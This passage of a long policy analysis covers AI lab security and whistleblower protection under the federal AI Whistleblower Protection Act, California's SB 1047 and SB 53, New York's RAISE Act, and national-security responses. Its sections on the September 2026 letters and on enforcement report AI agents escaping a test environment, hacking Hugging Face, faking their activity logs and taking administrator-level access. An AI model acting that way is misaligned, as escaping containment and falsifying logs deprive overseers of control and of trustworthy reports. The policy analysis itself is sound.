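The bill therefore gives more protection to people who warn about theft than to people who warn about other dangers. An engineer who reports that colleagues can copy a model does not have to show that the lapse is illegal, especially dangerous or badly handled by managers. The bill protects people who are mistaken only if their belief was reasonable. This is slightly stricter than the test Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, under which whistleblowers need only act in good faith.

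One of the definition's two gaps is that it covers only technology that is roughly state of the art at the time of the lapse. GPT-4 would have qualified in 2023 but not in 2026, even if a lab guarded it just as badly.

The other, more serious gap is in the bill's definition of emerging AI technology as an "artificial system", meaning a data system, software or tool that runs on machine learning. The definition easily covers model weights but may not cover algorithmic secrets, because a description of a new training method is not a system that runs on machine learning. If an employee had reported the weak security of the staff forum breached in early 2023, her report might therefore have fallen outside the definition. She could reply that someone who has the method can rebuild the system, or that she reasonably believed the bill covered her report. She could also call the leak a danger to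 national security, but then she would have to meet the harder test for an AI violation. Congress could close the gap by adding unpublished research methods to the definition.

The bill also limits protection to reports made to regulators, law-enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, the employee's supervisor, or anyone else working for the employer who has the authority to deal with the problem. Saunders's testimony to a Senate subcommittee would have qualified. Aschenbrenner's essay would not have, because the list leaves out journalists and the public.

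Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the Department of Labor. If the department has not decided within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Employees who win get their jobs back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force the dispute into private arbitration.

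### Aschenbrenner's memo under the bill

If Aschenbrenner's account of his memo and dismissal is accurate, the bill would have clearly protected some of what he did, had it been law in 2023, but would have given other parts no protection.

| What happened | Position under the bill | What OpenAI could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| He warned that foreign spies could steal model weights | Protected | Very little; he needed only a reasonable belief |
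| He warned that they could steal algorithmic secrets | Probably protected | Whether a research method counts as an "artificial system" |
| He gave the memo to a couple of leaders | Protected if they could act on it | How much authority each of them had |
| He showed it to a few colleagues | Unprotected, unless they could act on it | Whether this was what HR objected to |
| He gave it to a couple of directors | Probably protected | Whether an outside director is "working for" the company |
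| HR gave him a warning | Probably illegal if the memo was the reason | Whether HR objected to the memo or to his manner |
| He sent a planning document to three outside researchers | Unprotected | The bill would not settle whether it was confidential |
| OpenAI dismissed him | Illegal if the memo contributed | Whether it would have dismissed him anyway |

The bill never mentions boards, so its treatment of reports to directors is uncertain. This matters because the board, which supervises management, was the most important audience in Aschenbrenner's case. A director who is also an executive clearly works for the company. Ilya Sutskever, for instance, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 while leading Aschenbrenner's team, so a memo to him would have counted as a report to a supervisor. It is less clear whether a report to an independent director would count, though a few extra words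 in the bill would settle the question.

Whether the dismissal was illegal under the bill would depend on the reason for it. The bill borrows its rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the employee need only show that his report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. Under the aviation law, the employer can then avoid liability by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

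If Aschenbrenner could prove that OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him, he would easily meet the first test, and OpenAI would have great difficulty with the second. The company's best evidence might be its dismissal of Pavel Izmailov, if Izmailov had received no earlier warning. An investigation could reveal the text of Aschenbrenner's HR warning.

Even if Aschenbrenner had clearly won a case under the bill, he might not have recovered the nearly $1 million in shares he lost, because the bill doubles "back pay" without mentioning equity. Gitau and colleagues point out that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. If a court counted the shares as back pay, he could have received almost $2 million for them. Otherwise, he would have had to claim them as ordinary damages or hope to earn them after returning to his job.

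The bill would have helped Kokotajlo less, because it protects reports to officials and managers, and he gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in public. OpenAI could still have made him choose between keeping his shares and being free to talk to the press.

### Objections to the bill

The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the bill. Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, and three of them, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, also wrote the article on getting whistleblower protection right the first time. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the definition of an AI violation, and they want Congress to delete it. The phrase would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly,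 which no other federal whistleblower law requires. The company could defend itself by citing almost any response, however cosmetic.

They also want the bill to protect outside evaluators. AI labs often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them, and the testers may find problems the lab would prefer to hide. But a tester works for the testing organisation, so the bill may not protect her if the lab retaliates. Congress had to amend the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law against corporate fraud, to fix a similar gap. Grassley helped write the act's whistleblower section, and he and Senator Patrick Leahy later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

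Some of their other proposals would change the bill more:

- **Public disclosure.** They would protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to the fourth "Right to Warn" principle, and Achiam's objection applies to it too.
- **Gag clauses.** The bill stops a company from using an NDA against someone who has made a protected report, but the company can still ask people to sign one. An employee who doesn't know the law may simply obey the contract.
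- **Fines.** A company would pay up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, which would deter it far more than double pay for one engineer.
- **Timing.** If a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise.

The last proposal addresses the difficulty of establishing why an employee was fired. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The proposed presumption would make the company produce its evidence. If Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board in 2023, the presumption would not help him, because at least three months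 passed before his dismissal.

Employers could reasonably object that the bill is too broad. It covers "any failure or lapse in security" with no minimum level of seriousness, so a report about one weak password might count. A manager who suspects an employee of leaking might also hesitate to act if that employee had recently filed a security complaint, even though the law is meant to prevent theft. The bill reduces this risk by protecting only lawful acts and only reports to a short list of recipients, so an employee who copies weights to a private drive gets no protection by complaining first.

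### Where the bill stood in late 2026

The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, Senator Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a summary by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, dates a similar letter from more than 20 groups to 10 June 2025. More than a year later, the bill was still in that committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

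Grassley and Coons tried another route in June 2026, filing almost the same text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the text the best chance of a vote. They praised the amendment for adding contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them. The amendment can become law only if the Senate adopts it and negotiators from both chambers keep it. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

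A rival House draft by Trahan and Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The only item on the security of model weights in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) is a report.

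OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn gave supporters a new argument. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings showed the danger of letting the companies supervise themselves. On 31 October, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Warren and Trahan had made much the same request two years earlier, and the House Democrats still had no federal law to cite.

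### The letters of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Two senators who had heard Saunders testify about stolen models wrote to Altman about the incident.

Blumenthal wrote first, on 9 September, and asked for answers by 24 September. In the letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he said the break-in could be a federal crime and asked seven questions. He wanted a list of every earlier case in which OpenAI's models had escaped containment. He also asked whether the company had restricted what outside investigators could see and when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. Another question was why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that the company itself said was harder to monitor.

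Hawley opened an investigation through a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He sent Altman 16 questions about the incident and OpenAI's response, with answers due on 1 October, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, a TechSpot report by midian182. Blumenthal told Altman that the incident showed the need for compulsory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. By mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

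In July 2024, senators asked OpenAI how it protected itself from foreign adversaries. Two years later, Blumenthal asked how the company contained its models, and none of his seven questions mentioned theft. The change is understandable because the break-in had happened, while the theft of a frontier model was still a possibility, as far as the public knew.

But the two problems overlap. A lab that can't confine its own software may also struggle to confine an intruder, and isolated networks and limits on outgoing data help with both. The outside investigators did not examine a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which midian182 says was outside the scope of their work. Blumenthal could have asked whether any model weights were accessible during that compromise, the closest question in 2026 to the one nobody had asked Saunders.

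Grassley's bill is also better suited to the older worry that a person would acquire the technology. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the danger before the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. Her report would not have counted as disclosing an AI security vulnerability, because the bill defines that as a lapse that lets a person acquire the technology, and here the technology got out by itself. To be protected, she would have had to show that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI had failed to respond to it appropriately.

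## State laws in California and New York

Congress has debated protecting people who report weak security at AI labs. In 2024 California's legislature went further and passed SB 1047, which would have made weak security itself illegal. It was the first bill that Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo campaigned on after leaving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since passed milder laws, which mostly require companies to describe their precautions and then follow them.

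### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed at the end of August 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable measures to keep unauthorised people away from their most powerful models. Those measures would have had to suit the model's risks and allow for advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, often working for a state, who can hide inside a network for months.

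SB 1047 required developers to start protecting every covered model before training it. This avoided a gap in Saunders's later proposal to the Senate, under which new rules would have applied only after tests had shown a danger.

Newspapers paid more attention to the bill's "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have covered stolen ones.

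The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of those models. It was meant for the successors to GPT-4, the model Saunders used as his example. It would not have covered GPT-4 itself if RAND's figure of $78 million for that model's training is right.

A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state Attorney General about the theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. The reporting duty would have applied even if no one had been hurt. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have checked each developer's compliance every year.

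The whistleblower clauses protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. They could report to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company was breaking no law. An engineer who found that colleagues could copy a covered model would have had good grounds under the first test alone.

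### OpenAI's opposition and the former employees' reply

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation but opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. He said only a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

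Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's leaders within days. They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, and DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) quoted them as "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to the AI safety bill. They warned that developing frontier models without adequate precautions posed foreseeable risks of catastrophic harm to the public.

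They also pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. They thought California could not wait for Congress, which could still override the state if it passed its own law. They dismissed the idea that developers would leave, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their offices were.

OpenAI's argument for federal rules is strongest on espionage, because a state attorney general has no intelligence agency to consult and can't tell a lab which of its suppliers a Chinese agency has compromised. That is a reason for the federal government to help with the most demanding protections, but a weak reason to stop a state from requiring a company to fix security gaps that its own engineers can exploit. The former employees were also right not to count on Congress, which had still passed no comprehensive AI law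 two years later.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed SB 1047. They told Newsom that the dangers it was meant to address were "hypothetical", according to a 2026 article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a company used its model in a risky setting or for sensitive decisions. He did not rule out state regulation, and said California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

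Both objections have some force against a general safety law, but they apply poorly to theft. Once someone steals the weights, the developer's choice of setting no longer matters because the thief decides how to use them. Expensive models are also attractive targets because stealing one avoids the cost of training it. A rule about guarding weights can therefore reasonably start with the largest models, even if a rule about how companies use AI should not.

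### What SB 53 requires

A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost threshold. GPT-4 would probably still fall short, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about a fifth as many operations. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

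Each of them must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The reference to internal parties means the law covers insider threats.

The word "unreleased" is less clear. Read literally, it covers any weights the company has not published, even those of a model that customers already use through a chatbot. A company might argue that it covers only models still in development, but that reading would exclude a lab's most widely used products for no obvious reason.

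SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, but it requires a company to describe its practices and follow them. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, which is sensible because a full account of a lab's defences would help a thief. But the redactions may leave outsiders unable to tell a careful plan from a poor one, and the law requires no audit. An earlier draft required one every year, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

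The reporting rule is much narrower than SB 1047's. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If Chinese intelligence copied a model and studied it without hurting anyone, the lab would ordinarily have nothing to report under that clause. A report made only after a stolen model had injured someone would be much less useful as a warning.

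Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 protects algorithmic secrets in their own right. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system and read about designs but did not reach the models. That break-in would not have triggered either reporting rule.

### Who can report a lapse under SB 53

The law's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Saunders might have qualified because he worked on controlling advanced AI, but most of the hundreds of engineers he mentioned probably would not have. The protection applies when a covered employee reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem, but not to a journalist.

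The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers how a developer stores a model, so poor protection against theft can count. But the employee would need reason to think that the model could help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without human oversight or escape its users' control.

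Other employees can still use California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, so the wording of a company's framework is especially important. An engineer who discovers that 500 people can open a lab's model weights can report a violation if the lab promised to limit access to 50 named people, but may have nothing illegal to report if it promised only "appropriate access controls".

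Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Aschenbrenner says HR warned him for taking his security memo to the board. Under SB 53, a similar complaint made through that channel would reach the directors automatically, unless the employee accused one of them.

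### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a report on the theft of model weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes, and when she signed the bill that December, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's.

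Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, requires large developers to implement, publish and follow their frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Like California's law, New York's probably won't require them to report a theft that hurts nobody, because the amended Act borrows heavily from California's definitions.

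The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A developer now faces up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In exchange, New York gets an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. California has no such office. The department already regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. If its rules eventually specify what a framework must contain on access to weights, the New York law could become stricter than California's.

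The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting private-sector employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer's conduct is legal.

### Whether the flaws Saunders described would be illegal

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
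|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to secure** | Reasonable protection, starting before training | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| **Duty to disclose** | Published safety protocol; theft within 72 hours if it raised the risk of critical harm | Published framework; theft within 15 days if it causes death or injury | Published framework; incidents within 72 hours |
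| **Protection for staff** | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical risks | Special protection for staff who handle safety risks; older law for others | General labour law only |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney General; up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million; a state office writes rules |

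Suppose a lab today had the weakness Saunders described, and its model was large enough for all three laws to cover. For months at a time, hundreds of engineers could bypass the lab's access controls and take the model's weights.

The lab would very probably have violated SB 1047, because a developer that has to take foreign intelligence services into account can hardly call its protection reasonable if any of several hundred employees could defeat it. The lab's lawyers could still have disputed what was reasonable, especially for a model that posed little danger. The Attorney General could have sought a court order to fix the problem. Financial penalties would have been harder to get, because they required actual harm, theft of property or an imminent threat to public safety.

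Under SB 53, the flaw would be a violation if the lab's own written framework set a firm limit on access. With a vaguer framework, the lab might comply simply by having some controls and describing them fairly. A framework like OpenAI's 2023 statement about "insider threat safeguards" would be almost impossible to break. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep security promises as general as possible.

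The RAISE Act will have much the same effect unless New York's new office writes stricter rules. The penalties in both states are also small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, probably less than it would cost to overhaul how hundreds of researchers work with models.

### Enforcement since the Hugging Face break-in

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the Attorney General's office declined to comment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

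The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was a much bigger test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local reported both remarks.

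Snow was probably right about the clauses that require death or injury, but it is debatable whether another clause applies. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran, but the exclusion applies only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

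Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible because the bill's list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack, although annual audits might have found the weak test environment earlier. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the incident.

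Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. They let him seek broad changes to the company's practices, whereas SB 53 offers only a capped fine. Unfair competition law also covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still help his case.

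Bonta's complaint is about models escaping. Its opening allegations do not accuse OpenAI of letting anyone steal weights, but some resemble Saunders's Senate testimony. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put rapid development ahead of safety, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems, the kind of access someone trying to steal weights would want.

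OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act later that month, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

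Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. Trahan and Obernolte's House draft would override laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase describes most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, but it provides only for a report on the security of model weights.

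In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but with tougher federal rules in exchange. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress wrote the duty of care to include theft, it could bring back the central idea of SB 1047, that a developer must actually protect a dangerous model. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

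## How national-security officials and advisers responded

Aschenbrenner wrote his essay for people in power. According to Goldman, he meant it to be the AI era's version of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert US leaders to the Soviet threat. Over the next two and a half years, two presidents, a congressional advisory commission and members of both parties in Congress acted on some of the issues it covered. It is hard to show that any of them acted because of him, since some of this work had begun before he published.

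### Who read the essay

Ivanka Trump, the essay's best-known reader, praised it on X in September 2024, about six weeks before her father won the presidential election. She had advised him during his first term but held no office when she posted. Her post doesn't show that Donald Trump, or anyone who later wrote his AI policy, had read the essay.

Goldman reports that policymakers and national-security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around, and that by October 2025 he was holding private discussions with policymakers, but she names none of them. Scott Aaronson told her he had felt that "some general or national security person" would read the essay and demand action, but this reader was hypothetical.

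Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote with four co-authors. In the scenario, China steals the weights of an American lab's best model. This is the best-documented case of a senior official reading a forecast of this kind. No one in high office has made a comparable public statement about *Situational Awareness*.

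Aaronson also worried about what officials in Washington would take from the essay. He told Goldman that its message about beating China had arrived as people who wanted to speed up AI, such as Marc Andreessen and the Trump advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, were gaining influence. Even if Aschenbrenner did not want acceleration at all costs, Aaronson said, people who did would use his essay. Officials could adopt its argument about a race while ignoring what it said about securing the labs.

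### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. It came less than five months after the essay, but the timing was a coincidence, because Biden had ordered the memorandum in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which gave officials 270 days to draft it. The same order required companies training the largest models to tell the government what physical and cybersecurity measures protected their model weights. The White House was therefore asking about weight security before either Aschenbrenner or Saunders had left OpenAI.

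Biden's memorandum made it government policy to protect American AI companies and universities from foreign intelligence services and to give those organizations help where necessary. It lists the methods these services usually use, including research collaborations, investments, insiders and hacking. It calls model weights "critical technical artifacts", a term for anything that would make recreating or using a model much cheaper for an outsider.

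Biden gave the agencies three main tasks that bear on theft:

- The National Security Council's staff and the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities, so that spies would look harder for foreign threats to AI companies.
- The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the ways foreigners could most plausibly compromise them.
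- The committee that vets foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or weights.

The instruction to the investment committee covers algorithmic secrets as well as weights, but it applies only when a foreigner tries to buy a stake in a company. None of these tasks required a lab to change anything. If an intelligence agency warned OpenAI that a foreign service was targeting it, OpenAI could still let hundreds of engineers bypass its access controls.

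The deadlines were also badly timed. The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the 180-day deadline fell in April. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day, ending the requirement to report on the protection of model weights.

### The Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. The report's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

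The Commission proposed two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch authority and funding to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the AI industry's orders a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which defence orders suppliers must fill first. Despite the Manhattan Project name, the plan would pay private companies to go faster. It would not move researchers to a guarded site, the feature of the original project that Aschenbrenner most wanted to copy.

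The recommendation contains nothing about protecting the labs, which is strange for a body whose job is to study China. The comparison to the Manhattan Project makes the omission stranger, because Soviet spies stole a good deal of that project's work.

The Commission may have got the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI from Aschenbrenner, whose essay compares AI with the atomic bomb throughout and predicts a government project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the security consultancy Gladstone AI give this view some support in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They write that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with his essay. The Commission could easily have encountered it in the five months that followed. But the comparison is an obvious one, and the recommendation does not mention him. If he did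 influence the recommendation, the commissioners adopted his argument for a race but left out the security he thought a race depended on.

Harris and Harris argue that the omission matters because American spies are not allowed to break into American companies, while Chinese spies will. As a result, they say, an advance at a private lab may help Beijing before it helps Washington. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. On this view, spending more on insecure labs could simply speed up both countries.

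### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was the only federal measure of the period that directly set security conditions for model weights. Most of the rule concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also restricted the export of weights for the first time. This restriction covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California uses.

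Companies could store and use such weights abroad if they met the rule's security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models because anyone can already download them.

The rule addressed Aschenbrenner's worry about clusters outside allied democracies, but not Saunders's complaint. Because export law governs what leaves the country, a lab would have had to meet the standards for a model it kept in the Persian Gulf but not for a copy it kept in Texas. The strictest federal rules therefore applied to the copies furthest from the engineers who could most easily take them.

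On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so no company ever had to comply. Officials said the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and insult friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. These complaints were mostly about chips, but the decision also dropped the conditions on model weights. Dubach counts looser export controls among the ways policy has departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

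The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders, but it set no standard for the developers to meet.

### Gladstone's claim that the labs had already lost

Gladstone's April 2025 report makes stronger claims about lab security than Aschenbrenner or Saunders did. The Harrises write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and that other countries probably have too.

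They spent twelve months on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, people who had run hacking campaigns for governments, researchers and executives at the top labs, and data centre builders. They visited large commercial data centres with former special forces operators to assess their security, and talked to dozens of congressional offices about what politicians might accept.

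Some of their most alarming material comes from an earlier investigation, which ran from 2022 to early 2024 and led to a report in March 2024. Insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some top labs were shutting down researchers' calls for better security. Staff at one lab joked that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did.

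These interviews took place before OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and the Harrises had their own sources and route to the government, so they did not need his essay to learn about the problem. They do credit the essay with bringing the idea of a national project to a wide audience, the clearest case of government advisers citing him. But their work and his are not fully independent evidence, because both draw on what a small group of AI researchers believed about their own employers, and some of the same people may have talked to both.

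The public version does not prove the claim of regular theft, and it names no model, lab or date. In a footnote, the Harrises say later events have justified the insiders' concerns, and list Chinese hackers' emails to OpenAI staff, an engineer's theft of trade secrets from Google, and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These cases show that China was trying hard and sometimes succeeded, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. It is unclear whether the report's many redactions hide better evidence.

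The claim that China has penetrated the labs is easier to believe than the claim that it regularly takes their model weights. An intelligence service could have an informant or a compromised account at every lab and still be unable to copy terabytes of data unnoticed, though one informant might be enough to obtain algorithmic secrets.

A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises he guessed that security at the company was weak because its leaders expected the government to punish them lightly at most, but expected to lose everything if they fell behind in the race. He thought they understood the risk of espionage. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and the Harrises note that not everyone shares his view. His guess fits what Saunders told the Senate about research speed, though he attributes a more cynical motive to the leaders.

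The Harrises also heard that some labs try to stop technical staff from talking to the government. One former researcher told them that officials did not really know what was happening inside the labs. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, said legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab might be. The Harrises explain that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of badly protected companies.

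They acknowledge that most labs had improved their security somewhat since March 2024, but not by enough. They propose a secure project that begins with a new data centre, since nobody can quickly redesign chips or replace the Chinese-made components on which existing centres depend. They warn that officials don't yet take the military importance of superintelligence seriously enough to pay for security, but if construction waits until officials do, the facilities will still be years away.

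The Harrises make Aschenbrenner's argument about lead times in much more detail, covering buildings and supply chains, and their case depends just as heavily on short timelines. They wrote in April 2025 that the country might need to start building a secure data centre within months. They concede that superintelligence may not come soon, and that if it does, people may be unable to control it.

### The NSA playbook

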